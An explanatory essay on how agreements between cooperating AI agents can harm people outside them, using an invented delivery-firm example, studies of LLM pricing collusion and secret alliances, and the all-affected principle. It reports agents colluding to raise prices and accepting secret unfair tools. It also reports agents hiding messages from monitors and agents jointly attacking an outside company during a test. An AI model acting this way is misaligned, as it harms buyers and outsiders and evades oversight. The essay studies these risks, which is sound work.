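# Including affected people in the design and control of cooperating AI agents

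## How an agreement between AI agents can leave people out

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, taking actions such as sending messages, buying things or changing files. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A multi-agent system is a set of agents whose actions affect one another, whether one organisation runs them all or many do. The agents need not be a team. Gal and Grosz's *Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) gives the example of a self-driving car, which has to coordinate with the drivers and pedestrians around it even though it doesn't share a destination with them.

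AI agents already bargain over real goods on people's behalf. In the experiment described in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents running on the company's Claude models spent a week buying and selling the belongings of 69 employees. They closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and no employee approved a deal before it closed. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue that access, rather than technical ability, is now the main limit on such agents, since websites can still block them.

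Agreements between AI agents are attractive because they could take much less effort to make. Finding someone to deal with, settling the terms and enforcing them all take effort, which economists call transaction costs. *The Coasean Singularity*, a chapter on markets with AI agents, predicts that agents will cut these costs dramatically. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for a British public research funder, looks forward to agents that negotiate as people's faithful representatives. If deals become that much easier, people with agents will presumably make many more of them, and more of those deals will affect people who took no part in them.

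Researchers on cooperation between AI systems mostly follow the definition in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), under which agents cooperate when they find ways to improve their joint welfare. This joint welfare includes only that of the cooperating agents and the principals behind them. The paper also sorts situations by how far the parties' interests agree, from pure common interest through mixed motives to pure conflict, and notes that pure conflict occurs almost only in two-player games. When there is a third player, some pair can usually gain by cooperating, "if only against the third player".

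Affected people are all those whose interests a system's decisions help or harm, whether or not they use the system. An agreement's outsiders are the affected people who have no agent and no say in it. Collusion is cooperation between agents that is unwanted because it comes at the expense of others.

This can happen without any agent malfunctioning or betraying its principal. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, use a small game to show how agents with nearly the right goals can still produce a bad result. Two agents provide a service together. Each picks a quality from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as the lower choice. An agent's payoff is the quality of the service plus a bonus of 4 for having picked the lower number (2 in a tie). If both pick 7, each gets 9, but an agent that drops to 6 gets 10. Whenever both pick the same quality above 0, either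 can gain by going one lower. The only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices that neither agent has a reason to leave, is for both to pick 0, which gives each a payoff of 2. These agents do badly because they fail to cooperate. In the next case, two agents cooperate successfully, and the harm falls on other people.

### The delivery example

The delivery example is an invented case, figures included. Two delivery firms serve the same district, and each has an AI agent that plans its routes and may strike agreements with the other firm's agent. The agents have two joint plans to choose from. One is a shared night route through a residential street. It is worth 6,000 euros a month to each firm, and it costs the residents, in noise and lost sleep, what they would themselves value at 15,000 euros a month. The other is a shared depot with deliveries by day, worth 3,000 euros a month to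 each firm, at a cost to the residents of 1,000 euros for some extra daytime traffic. If the agents agree on nothing, everything stays as it is. In units of 1,000 euros a month:

| Invented plan | Firm A | Firm B | Residents | All three together | Product of the firms' gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Night route | +6 | +6 | −15 | −3 | 36 |
| Shared day depot | +3 | +3 | −1 | +5 | 9 |

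The last column comes from standard bargaining theory. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked what two rational parties of equal bargaining skill should expect from a negotiation, and set the value of no cooperation at zero for both. He then listed conditions for a reasonable bargain. No other available bargain may give both parties more. Parties in identical positions must gain the same amount. The chosen bargain must not change if options the parties would not have chosen are removed, or if either party's gains are measured in different units. The only rule that meets all these conditions is to choose the bargain with the largest product of the two gains. For the firms' agents, that is the night route, with a product of 36 against 9.

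The choice of the night route does not depend on using the product. Nash also lets the parties toss a coin between plans, but any mixture of the two plans gives each firm less than 6. If they can pay each other, as he also allows, they pick the plan with the largest joint total and share the money equally. That is again the night route (12 against 6), with 6 for each firm. Any rule that never settles on a plan when another is better for both negotiators will choose it too. Real agents built on language models may bargain nothing like Nash's idealised pair, but they would have to bargain rather badly to choose the depot.

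So the agents pick a plan that makes the three parties together 3,000 euros a month worse off, instead of one that would make them 5,000 better off. Neither agent counts the residents' −15, because neither agent's principal bears that loss.

Now suppose the residents are a party to the negotiation and can refuse. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) describes Nash's rule for any number of negotiators. An agreement needs everyone's consent, so nobody has to accept less than they would have without a deal. But the power to refuse is not enough by itself to produce a good result. The residents lose under both plans, by 15 or by 1, so if they can only refuse, they should refuse both, and the depot's 5,000 euros a month then go to waste.

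Payments change that. Under the night route, the firms would have to pay the residents 15 to cover their loss, but the firms gain only 12 between them. No division of the money can make all three parties better off, so the night route is ruled out. Under the depot, a payment of 1 covers the residents' loss and leaves 5 to share among the three parties. If the residents received only 1, their gain would be zero, and so would the product of the three gains. The product of three numbers with a fixed sum is largest when the numbers are equal, so each party should gain 5/3. Each firm therefore pays 4/3 (about 1,333 euros a month) out of its gain of 3. The residents receive 8/3, which leaves them 5/3 (about 1,667 euros) after covering their loss of 1.

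Each firm ends with 5/3 instead of the 6 it could have had by excluding the residents. The difference is more than 4,000 euros a month, so there is no reason to expect firms to include the residents unprompted.

The result also depends on what happens when talks fail. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, imagines a similar scene in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. Residents' agents set a price for entering their street, and a delivery truck's agent either pays it or takes another route. He builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that polluters and their neighbours could settle disputes privately if bargaining were cheap enough. Krier concedes that somebody must first decide whether people start with a right to quiet or others start with a right to make noise, and he regards this as a collective choice that agents cannot make for us.

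In the invented example, if the firms may use the street at night without asking anyone, the fallback is the night route, which leaves each firm 6,000 euros a month better off and the residents 15,000 worse off. Moving from there to the depot raises the total by 8,000, and an equal split gives each party about 2,700 more than its fallback. The parties again agree on the depot, but this time the residents pay the firms about 11,300 euros a month for it. The residents end up about 12,300 euros a month worse off than before any trucks came, while each firm ends up about 8,700 better off. If the residents cannot raise the money, the trucks may use their street at night anyway.

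The example simplifies in two ways. It treats the residents as one party with one loss, although people on the same street sleep differently and disagree. It also uses money to measure what they care about, which Nash considers a satisfactory approximation only in some cases. A parent whose child has asthma may not accept the night route for any amount of money.

### Does more cooperative skill help everyone?

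In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues warned that better cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate, but may harm those outside the group. Their examples mostly involve people rather than machines: criminals who build trust through reputation systems on hidden websites, bidders who collude in an auction, and groups that work together to move wealth from the rest of society to themselves. They add that pricing algorithms may make collusion between firms more likely, even if the firms never communicate.

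They also worried about coercion, by which they mean getting something from another party through threats or force. The skills that help an agent cooperate can also help it coerce. An agent that understands what another party needs also understands where it is weak, and an agent that can make believable promises can also make believable threats. In the delivery example, a believable threat would have the same effect as a change in the law. If the firms' agents convince the residents that the trucks will come at night unless someone pays, the fallback moves from zero to the night route, and the residents are back in the negotiation that costs them 12,300 euros a month.

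Yet designers cannot simply remove coercion, as Dafoe and colleagues point out, because much cooperation depends on it. A contract holds because the parties accept a penalty for breaking it. Likewise, the residents' refusal is effective only if a court or public authority would stop the trucks.

They respond to these dangers with a baseline hypothesis that large, broadly distributed increases in cooperative skill are on balance good for welfare. They support it with two theoretical arguments and a historical one, all of which depend mostly on the increase being broadly distributed.

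Dafoe and colleagues argue that cooperation immediately benefits those who cooperate, that any harm to outsiders is a second-order effect, and that if cooperative skill is widespread, the immediate benefits should often exceed the harm. But "second-order" describes where the harm comes in the chain of causes, not how large it is. In the example of the two firms and their street, the immediate benefit is 12 and the harm is 15. Dafoe and colleagues say that the strength of their argument depends on the social context. It is very strong if everyone an agreement affects can refuse it, because anyone it would leave worse off can block it. When outsiders have no agent, someone would have to add up the harms in each case to know whether the benefits exceed them, and the agents' principals have little reason to do so.

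Another argument is that when everyone gets better at coercion, the gains offset one another, much as two chess players who both train remain about equally matched, whereas gains in cooperation add up. This may well be true between the two delivery firms, but it isn't true for residents without an agent, because only the other side has gotten better at coercion. The argument also applies best to coercion that merely moves wealth around. For destructive coercion, it relies on deterrence, and people who have no way to respond to a threat can't deter anyone.

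The broadest argument is historical. Single cells combined into organisms, and tribes gave way to cities, states and a global economy. Larger cooperative structures seem to have been more effective than small parasitic ones, so better cooperation plausibly favours arrangements that include more people. This seems weak as evidence about outsiders, because it covers only the structures that won, and a structure can be effective without being good for the people it displaced or absorbed. The paper also names competition between groups as a plausible driver of these transitions, which suggests that much of the cooperation within groups was directed at outsiders. Even if the long trend is real, it runs over centuries or longer, and residents with trucks on their street at three in the morning need an answer sooner. A coalition presumably widens when its members need something from people outside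 it, but two firms with a legal right to use a public road need nothing from the residents.

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, distinguish three ways in which people can differ: whether they can get and use an agent at all, how good it is, and how many they can run at once. They stress that a working agent requires tools, connections to other systems and some expertise as well as access to an AI model, and that some people will choose not to use one. They also allow that cheap and widely available agents could narrow existing gaps. Krier is more hopeful. He expects costs to fall towards zero and proposes public support for people who cannot pay, on the model of public defenders. But one version of his scheme would reserve generous credits for matters such as democratic decisions and health care and withhold them from disputes over garage parking, and it isn't obvious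 whether a dispute over street noise would qualify.

People who have an agent may still have a poor one. In two of the four parallel runs of its experiment, Anthropic randomly assigned each participant's agent to either its strongest model at the time or its smallest. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. The participants did not notice the difference, and on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair, they rated the stronger model's deals 4.05 and the weaker model's 4.06. This was a pilot study of the company's own self-selected staff, with small sums at stake, so the exact figures may not carry over. The failure to notice is more worrying, because one would normally expect complaints to reveal such a gap.

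A weak agent could hurt the residents of the invented street in two ways. The milder one is to get them a smaller share of the gains. Kıbrıs describes a version of Nash's rule with weights for bargaining power, and if the residents' weight is one tenth, they gain 0.5 from the depot instead of the 5/3 they would gain with equal weights. The more serious one is to accept a deal that leaves them worse off. Suppose their agent, after a short interview (those in *Project Deal* took less than ten minutes), puts the harm from the night route at 6 when it is really 15. The night route now looks worth 6 in total against the depot's 5, so the three agents choose it, share the apparent surplus at 2 each, and have each firm pay the residents 4. All three agents report a gain, but the residents receive 8 for a loss of 15, which leaves them 7,000 euros a month worse off than if there had been no agreement.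 The right to refuse doesn't protect the residents from such a deal if the agent exercising it doesn't know how much they stand to lose.

### Three moments for including people

People can be involved in a system of cooperating AI agents while designers are building it, while the agents are working, or when someone later reviews what the agents did.

Inclusion in design means that affected people help decide what the agents may agree to and what they must count as a cost. Gal and Grosz say designers should engage the people whom an agent's decisions may affect, as well as those who will work with it, so that patients help design a hospital's agent alongside doctors and nurses. In the delivery example, the residents might have both firms' agents count their losses, and the agents would then compare −3 with +5 and choose the depot. Or the residents might obtain a rule against night routes through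 residential streets. One such decision can govern thousands of later agreements, but it covers only what people thought of at the time. Gal and Grosz warn that developers build models for one purpose and others then use them for another. Similarly, a rule written for vans may not cover delivery robots.

Inclusion in operation means that affected people, or someone speaking for them, can object, refuse or ask for payment while the agents negotiate. The three-way bargain in which each party gets 5/3 is an example. This kind of inclusion can deal with circumstances that no designer foresaw, but it takes time, and speed is a large part of why people use agents. *Cooperative AI and Governance*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's notes from a 2024 research retreat, predicts that those who reduce human oversight of their agents will gain a competitive advantage, which will undermine efforts to keep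 the oversight in place. The agents in *Project Deal* needed no human approval, though Anthropic said it does not think people should deploy agents this way in the real world.

Review afterwards lets affected people have an agreement examined, and then have it changed or ended, or receive compensation. It doesn't slow anything down, and it uses evidence of what happened, whereas design and negotiation have to rely on forecasts. The Cooperative AI Foundation notes that people can audit past uses of algorithms and correct them retroactively, and contrasts this with real-time decisions in diplomacy or war, where the consequences can be larger. Some harm can't be corrected in everyday settings either. If a review of the invented night route comes after three months, the residents will have lost sleep and quiet worth 45,000 euros and the firms will have gained 36,000 euros in total, so even if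 the firms handed over their whole gain, 9,000 euros of the loss would remain uncompensated. A review also requires a record of what the agents agreed, and residents need to know that there was an agreement.

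## Testing whether agents' cooperation harms outsiders

To test whether an agreement between AI agents harms outsiders, an evaluator first lists the parties, which are the cooperating agents and the principals they act for, and then lists everyone else the agreement affects. The evaluator then measures which of these outsiders are worse off than they would have been if the agents had not cooperated. In the delivery example, the outsiders include the residents, the firms' customers and any rival couriers. The night route leaves the residents 15,000 euros a month worse off than they would be without the agreement.

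*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) takes a similar definition from earlier work. The members of an alliance collude if every member does better, and every non-member does worse, than they would have without the alliance. This definition suits experiments in which everyone affected is a player, but it needs two changes for use elsewhere. The non-members must include people who have no agent and take no part, such as the residents. Harm to some non-members, rather than all of them, should also be enough to count as collusion. Otherwise the firms could defend the night route by pointing to customers who now get their parcels before breakfast.

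The baseline is the easiest part to get wrong or manipulate. Suppose that without an agreement, each firm would send its own trucks down the street at night, costing the residents 20,000 euros a month. The shared route costs them 15,000, so the agreement leaves them 5,000 better off. Their complaint is then about trucks at night, not cooperation between agents. The firms therefore have a reason to claim that they would have run the trucks anyway. One way to check this claim is to see whether either firm runs night trucks in districts where it has no such agreement.

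### When harm to outsiders counts as collusion

Harm to outsiders is too broad a criterion by itself. If the shared day depot lets the two firms cut their prices, a third courier may lose customers and fall below its baseline. Banning every agreement with such an effect would protect the courier from competition at its customers' expense. The test should depend on how the loss comes about. The courier loses because customers freely choose a better offer, whereas the residents lose because the firms impose noise on them that they cannot refuse. When sellers cooperate to keep prices high, buyers lose because they can no longer get a better offer.

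Secrecy and intent, on the other hand, are too narrow as tests. In the delivery example, both firms could publish their agreement and sincerely wish the residents well, and the residents would still lose just as much sleep. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) notes that collusion usually means secretive cooperation at someone else's expense, typically in breach of a law, rule or ethical standard. It defines AI collusion more widely, as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. According to the paper, it may be hard to attribute intention to a simple trading program, and existing law may not cover what the program does. The usual distinction between explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate, and tacit collusion, in which they don't, may also not apply to agents that communicate in unfamiliar ways.

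Calling losses "unwanted" doesn't settle which ones are acceptable, and economists have two standard criteria for deciding. Under the Pareto criterion, an agreement passes only if it leaves nobody worse off. Under the compensation criterion, it passes if the winners gain enough to cover the losers' losses, whether or not they pay them. The night route fails both, because the firms gain 12,000 euros a month and the residents lose 15,000. The day depot fails the Pareto criterion, because the residents lose 1,000, but passes the compensation criterion, because the firms gain 6,000. If the firms pay the residents at least 1,000, the depot passes both (leaving aside the rival courier, whom nobody would expect them to compensate). Without that payment, the compensation criterion would let firms repeatedly impose small losses on the same street.

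### Pricing agents

Most of the evidence on collusion between agents comes from simulated markets. In each round, several agents acting as sellers set their prices, and a formula determines how much the buyers, who are the outsiders, purchase from each. The baseline is the competitive price, at which no seller could gain by changing its own price alone. The monopoly price would maximise the sellers' combined profit.

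In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) used Q-learning, a method by which a program learns from trial and error how much each choice is likely to earn. Their programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. If one cut its price, the other responded with low prices for a while, and then both raised their prices again. Later researchers disputed whether the programs were coordinating or had failed to try enough alternatives. Buyers pay the high price either way, but the answer matters for choosing a remedy. The programs also needed long training, so it was easy to doubt that firms would use them.

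Language models need no such training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two agents running on GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit, and could leave notes for itself, but the two could not communicate. They were told to maximise long-run profit. One version of the instructions also told them not to do anything that would undermine profitability, while another reminded them that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. In 21 runs with each version, both led to prices above the competitive level, and the first brought profits close to those of a monopoly.

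Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war, but 221 of those leaned towards avoiding one. To test whether this concern affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and reran it from there. The agent then set a substantially higher price. The main results also held with a much newer model, GPT-5.2.

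In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and found the same difference between the two instructions but lower prices overall. With the first instruction, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price and only about 5% above the monopoly price. With the second, the average price was below the competitive level. A few words that look harmless to the firm writing them can therefore determine whether buyers pay more than the competitive price.

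The choice of model matters too. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, ran markets with four sellers, using the cheapest models from four companies. When all four sellers used Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would make over competitive sellers. The figure was 72% for Gemini, 24% for DeepSeek and nothing for GPT. The GPT agents gained nothing because their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that they drove buyers away, not because they were competing. An index based on sellers' profits therefore shows no collusion in a market where buyers pay more than they would to a monopolist, so Lee reports prices as well. Tests for harm to outsiders should measure the effects on outsiders as well as the parties' gains.

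The buyers' loss can be calculated from Lee's demand formula. Moving from the competitive price of 1.33 to the monopoly price of 2.05 raises the four sellers' combined profit by about 0.48 per potential buyer. It lowers consumer surplus, the standard measure of what buyers gain from being able to buy, by about 0.66. The sellers' gain is too small to compensate the buyers, so full collusion in this market fails both criteria, as the night route does.

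Sellers can also collude by dividing up a market instead of raising prices together. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model agents chose how much of each of several goods to produce and ended up dividing the goods among themselves, again without being told to collude.

### How far the experiments predict deployed behaviour

The best evidence from a real market concerns older software. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing programs widely in 2017. According to research that Hammond and colleagues summarise, adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competing stations. Lee, citing the same research, adds that margins in these markets rose only when both stations had adopted the software. One would expect this if the programs were responding to each other, but not if each was merely better at setting prices.

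There is little public field data on language models, so Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tried to make the laboratory more like a real market, where sellers differ. Their agents ran on versions of DeepSeek-R1. "Patient" agents were told to maximise profit over a long period, and short-sighted ones over a short period.

| Sellers in the simulated market | Price above the competitive level |
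|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one on a smaller model | 21% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that keeps adapting | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Some differences between sellers seem to protect buyers, but a difference in model size did not. Lee likewise found no significant difference overall between markets that mixed models from several companies and markets that used only one. Mixed markets that included Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models. Having more sellers does not reliably protect buyers either. Four sellers raised prices by only 11% in the experiments by Keppo and colleagues, but four Claude agents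 took most of the monopoly profit in Lee's.

These experiments could overstate or understate collusion in real markets. Real demand changes, and real firms have different costs, which may make collusion harder. Lee also used cheap models with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum, and firms may deploy stronger ones. But Fish and colleagues let their agents interact only through prices, and they point out that collusion could be worse where agents can send messages. The experiments show that ordinary instructions can lead to collusion, and they identify some things that make it stronger or weaker, but they don't establish how often it will happen in real markets. A firm that wants to know should test the models, instructions and data it plans to use, and then compare prices before and after deployment, as the petrol researchers did.

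### Secret alliances and shared biases

The pricing agents drifted into collusion, but Zeng and Rudzicz tested whether agents would accept an open offer to join an alliance. In two four-player games, they offered an agent either a private channel to one other player or secret strategic hints for the pair. They described the tool as secret and unfair to the others, and the agent could refuse it. Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time.

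The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. Yet when the offer described the same tools neutrally, they accepted between 49% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the tool. They were much less willing to accept harmless tools described just as neutrally, so they weren't agreeing to everything. When the offer raised ethical concerns instead, acceptance among the larger models fell to 16% or less, but someone recruiting partners for collusion has no reason to raise those concerns. A test that uses only openly unfair offers will therefore make some models look safer than they are.

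The alliances hurt the other players. In a bluffing game, small models with a private channel scored about 32 points a game, up from about 10. They also challenged other players' claims 31% of the time instead of 98%, apparently because they had promised not to expose each other. A sudden drop in how often agents check one another could therefore be a warning sign in real systems. In a game about harvesting apples beside a shared river, the scores of players outside the alliance almost stopped growing. Zeng and Rudzicz measured these losses only with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which are weak by current standards.

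Agents can also produce a harmful pattern without forming an alliance. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had populations of language-model agents play a game in which pairs of agents each picked a name from a list and scored if the names matched. Each agent had access only to its own recent rounds. Whole populations still settled on a single name, and they favoured some names over others even when agents tested individually showed no preference. The names were arbitrary, so this harmed nobody. But if agents that screen tenants for different landlords settled on a convention this way, some applicants could be at a disadvantage with every landlord, and a test of any single agent might find nothing wrong. Detecting this would require running the agents together and comparing the results for different groups of applicants.

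In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that in July OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test had jointly attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack harmed Hugging Face, an outsider to the agents' cooperation.

### Why aligned agents can still harm outsiders

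One might hope to prevent all this by making each agent do what its principal wants. Hammond and colleagues use the word alignment in this sense, and argue that it is not enough when several agents interact. The agents in the delivery example are already aligned with their firms. So, more or less, were the pricing agents that Fish and colleagues studied, since their instructions asked for long-run profit and they delivered it. Better alignment could make things worse for buyers if it made agents more skilful at keeping prices up. (It would help the buyers in Lee's GPT markets a little, because prices there were too high even for the sellers.)

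Principals can care about outsiders. Fish and colleagues imagine a merchant who doesn't want to collude and asks the model whether it might. When they asked GPT-4, it replied that it would not help with collusion. Several such merchants could use the same model in good faith and still end up with collusive prices. Their good intentions have no effect unless someone turns them into an instruction the agent can follow, and a merchant whose agent follows it may earn less than competitors who give no such instruction.

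Some writers use "alignment" more broadly, to mean that a system does what is good and not only what its principal wants. This definition would cover outsiders, but it doesn't specify how much a resident's sleep should count against a firm's profit.

### Which remedies against collusion carry over

Competition authorities have long dealt with collusion between people. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts the authorities' remedies into sanctions, leniency for those who confess, monitoring, market design and governance, and suggests a version of each for AI agents.

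Sanctions have some experimental support. Garra tested three remedies on agents given the instruction that had produced high prices, and measured prices on an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. Without any remedy, the index was 0.57. A warning that someone was monitoring the market reduced it to 0.24. Deducting expected damages from the agents' profits, in proportion to how far and how long they had overcharged, reduced it to 0.08, although nobody had told the agents about the deduction. Each figure comes from only seven runs with one model, but Lee describes another experiment from 2026 with a similar result, in which outside enforcement reduced collusion between agents and a ban written into their instructions did not.

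Idowu and colleagues argue that punishing agents is difficult because joint behaviour is hard to trace to a particular agent, and because a developer can alter an agent slightly and relaunch it with a clean record. Charging the firm largely avoids these problems, since the firm received the profit and cannot change its identity as easily. Damages based on the overcharge also require no proof of intent, but they do require the competitive price as a baseline. Garra could calculate that price from a formula, whereas a real authority would have to estimate it and defend the estimate.

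Leniency seems less promising for pricing agents. It works on human cartels because the members have something to confess. The truck maker MAN, for example, avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros by revealing a cartel to the European Commission. The pricing agents studied by Fish and colleagues had made no agreement and had nothing to reveal except prices that everyone could already see. It is therefore doubtful that a similar reward for agents would be particularly effective against tacit collusion, as Idowu and colleagues expect. Leniency fits secret alliances better, because an agent invited to join one has something to report.

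Agents are in one way easier to monitor than executives, because investigators can rewind an agent and run it again under different conditions. What agents write is less reliable evidence, because their stated reasons may not be what drove their choices and they can hide messages in ordinary text. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 passed hidden messages to another model without detection 26% of the time. Investigators would therefore be unwise to clear a group of agents because their transcripts look innocent while outsiders are losing money.

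Of the measures authorities use against collusion, changes to the market itself may carry over best to AI agents. These include using sealed bids, limiting what sellers can learn about each other's plans, and helping new competitors enter. Keppo and colleagues' results on unequal access to data support this approach, although prices in their experiments were higher with three sellers than with two. In Garra's market, adding a seller that set random prices around the old competitive level pushed the other two sellers' prices below the new competitive level. Rules designed for people can miss the problem altogether. Some authorities make bidders certify that they have not consulted their competitors, which a firm using pricing agents like those in these experiments could truthfully do.

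These remedies mostly protect outsiders by restoring competition, which helps buyers but not necessarily the residents in the delivery example. Two firms that compete fiercely might each decide to send trucks at night, and banning cooperation between their agents would also rule out the shared depot. Idowu and colleagues call the difficulty of separating harmful collusion from useful cooperation the boundary problem. Competition law draws that boundary largely to protect customers, and the residents may not be customers of either firm.

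## Deciding who is affected and how much say they get

Competition law gives customers a claim against firms that collude. The residents in the delivery example need a claim that doesn't depend on buying anything, and the all-affected principle from democratic theory provides one. In its generic form, as stated by Angell and Huseby (2020) in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, the principle is that people should get a say in a decision if and only if it affects their interests.

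Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the principle back to Roman law and note that many attribute its modern use to the political scientist Robert Dahl. Dahl thought it was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he saw that it could have absurd results. A friend in Latin America had suggested to him, half seriously, that people there should take part in US elections because US politics affects them so much.

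### From being affected to having a say

Premise by premise, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A decision will make things better or worse for certain people.
2. Their interests all deserve equal consideration.
3. People are usually the best judges of their own interests.
4. People should be the authors of their own lives, and at least co-authors of the decisions they can only make collectively.
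5. So everyone whose interests the decision affects should have a say in it.

Equal consideration alone would not require giving people a say, because a planner could weigh everyone's interests without asking anyone. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, adds the premise that people know their own interests best. If they do, giving them a vote is the best way to bring those interests into a decision. Without a vote, their interests can be misjudged, as when the invented agent put the residents' loss at 6,000 euros instead of 15,000. Angell and Huseby rely on the premise about authorship, which gives the residents a claim to a say even if a planner estimates their losses correctly.

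The words "only if" in the principle also exclude people with nothing at stake. This needs a further argument, presumably that their votes would dilute the votes of people whose lives the decision shapes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey report in *Democracy and Proportionality* that Gustaf Arrhenius defended both inclusion and exclusion in a 2005 paper on the boundary problem, the question of who belongs to the group that decides. A vote can't settle that question, because someone would first have to decide who may vote on it. One response is to take existing groups as given, as the two delivery firms do when they treat their agreement as a matter between themselves. Goodin objects that, on this view, it would have been a mistake to demand votes for women or workers in the name of democracy.

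### Objections to the all-affected principle

Who is affected by a decision depends on what is decided, which depends on who takes part. If the firms' agents choose the night route, they affect the people on the street, whereas choosing the depot mostly affects people who live near it. It therefore seems impossible to list the participants without already knowing the result.

Goodin first answered this in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007) by proposing to include everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision arising from any possible agenda. This avoids the circularity but includes almost everybody, and Goodin accepts that, ideally, the whole world would vote on every decision. He adds that including people with no interest in a matter does no harm, because they will vote at random and won't affect the outcome.

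People with no stake in a decision can change its outcome even if they vote at random. Suppose 50 residents vote against the night route, and 10,000 people elsewhere in the city, who don't care, toss coins. On average the coin tossers' votes cancel out, but a lead of 100 votes either way would not be unusual, and the night route would win about 30% of the time. Also, few people have exactly nothing at stake, and someone who stands to gain 4 euros will vote for that gain rather than at random.

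This circularity is easier to avoid with AI agents, because their owners decide beforehand what the agents may agree to. One can therefore replace "any possible agenda" with "anything the agents have permission to agree to". If two agents may choose only among the roads and depots of one district, the list of affected people covers those who live, work or travel there, rather than everyone in the world. Choosing the permissions also affects people, so someone has to ask who should take part in that choice.

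Robert Nozick gave another objection to the principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined four men proposing to the same woman. Her answer would affect each of them deeply, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. So it seems a decision can affect people deeply without giving them any right to a say in it.

One might reply that she has by far the most at stake, so any sensible weighting of votes would let her win. That works against four suitors, but disappointments add up, and a woman doesn't lose the right to choose her husband by being sufficiently popular. Brighouse and Fleurbaey leave each person in charge of matters in which only she has a stake, such as her thoughts and movements, but this doesn't quite cover the case either, because the suitors do have a stake. Angell and Huseby's appeal to autonomy supplies a better answer. As they understand it,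 autonomy requires a set of individual rights and liberties that are not up for a vote, and it requires a shared say only in decisions that people have to make collectively. (The suitors have had a say in a weaker sense anyway, since they were free to propose.)

The firms might argue that they too are free to choose their partners. That is a fair answer to the rival courier, who is in much the same position as a rejected suitor, but not to the residents, who only want the firms to let them sleep as they did before.

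The main rival to the all-affected principle is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to everyone who must obey an authority. It is based on the idea that a government's power to command needs a justification that the people under its command can accept. The resulting list of people is much shorter and more definite, and it excludes Nozick's suitors without a special exception. It would also exclude the residents, since the two firms cannot order them to do anything. The residents would have a claim only against the city, which makes the traffic rules and where they already vote.

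That might be enough if the city acts quickly. But Fung and Gray ask why influence should follow only government authority when so many vital interests depend on decisions made elsewhere. The all-subjected principle also has awkward cases, such as tourists, who must obey the road rules of the countries they visit but have no vote on them. Goodin treats tourists as an exception and suggests that the real rule is to give the vote to people who intend to stay.

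The all-affected principle seems the better guide for drawing up a list of affected people, because a list that is too long creates some extra work, but one that is too short leaves out people nobody will think to look for. Fung and Gray describe a modest use of the principle as a tripwire, in which somebody should investigate if a decision harms the important interests of someone who has no influence on it. People on the list are then entitled to have someone check what the decision does to them, and whether they also get a vote is decided separately.

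### Listing the people at the end of a chain of agents

Designers have long distinguished direct stakeholders, who use a system, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it without using it. *Which Humans?* (Mihalcea, Andalibi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of algorithms that help decide where to place children in care. Caseworkers may use such a system, but its results affect foster children and foster families, and leaving any of these groups out of the design can lead to decisions that endanger the children. Involving them seems to help. Stapleton and colleagues found that including parents in the design of a child-welfare algorithm gave a richer picture of where it might fall short, as reported in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025).

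These are cases of a single system with an identifiable owner. When several agents with different owners act on one another's outputs, someone has to follow the effects from one owner to the next. A workable procedure starts with what each agent sends out (messages, bookings, payments, changes to files) rather than with what its owner says it is for. For each output, one asks who or what acts on it next. If the answer is another agent, one follows that agent's outputs in turn, until the chain reaches people. Then one writes down what changes for them, how many they are, and how much it matters to each. For the night route, part of the list might look like this:

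| Invented output | Who acts on it next | Whom it reaches | Do they use the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared night route | Drivers of both firms | Residents of the street | No |
| Demand for night drivers | A staffing company's agent | Drivers and their families | Only the drivers |
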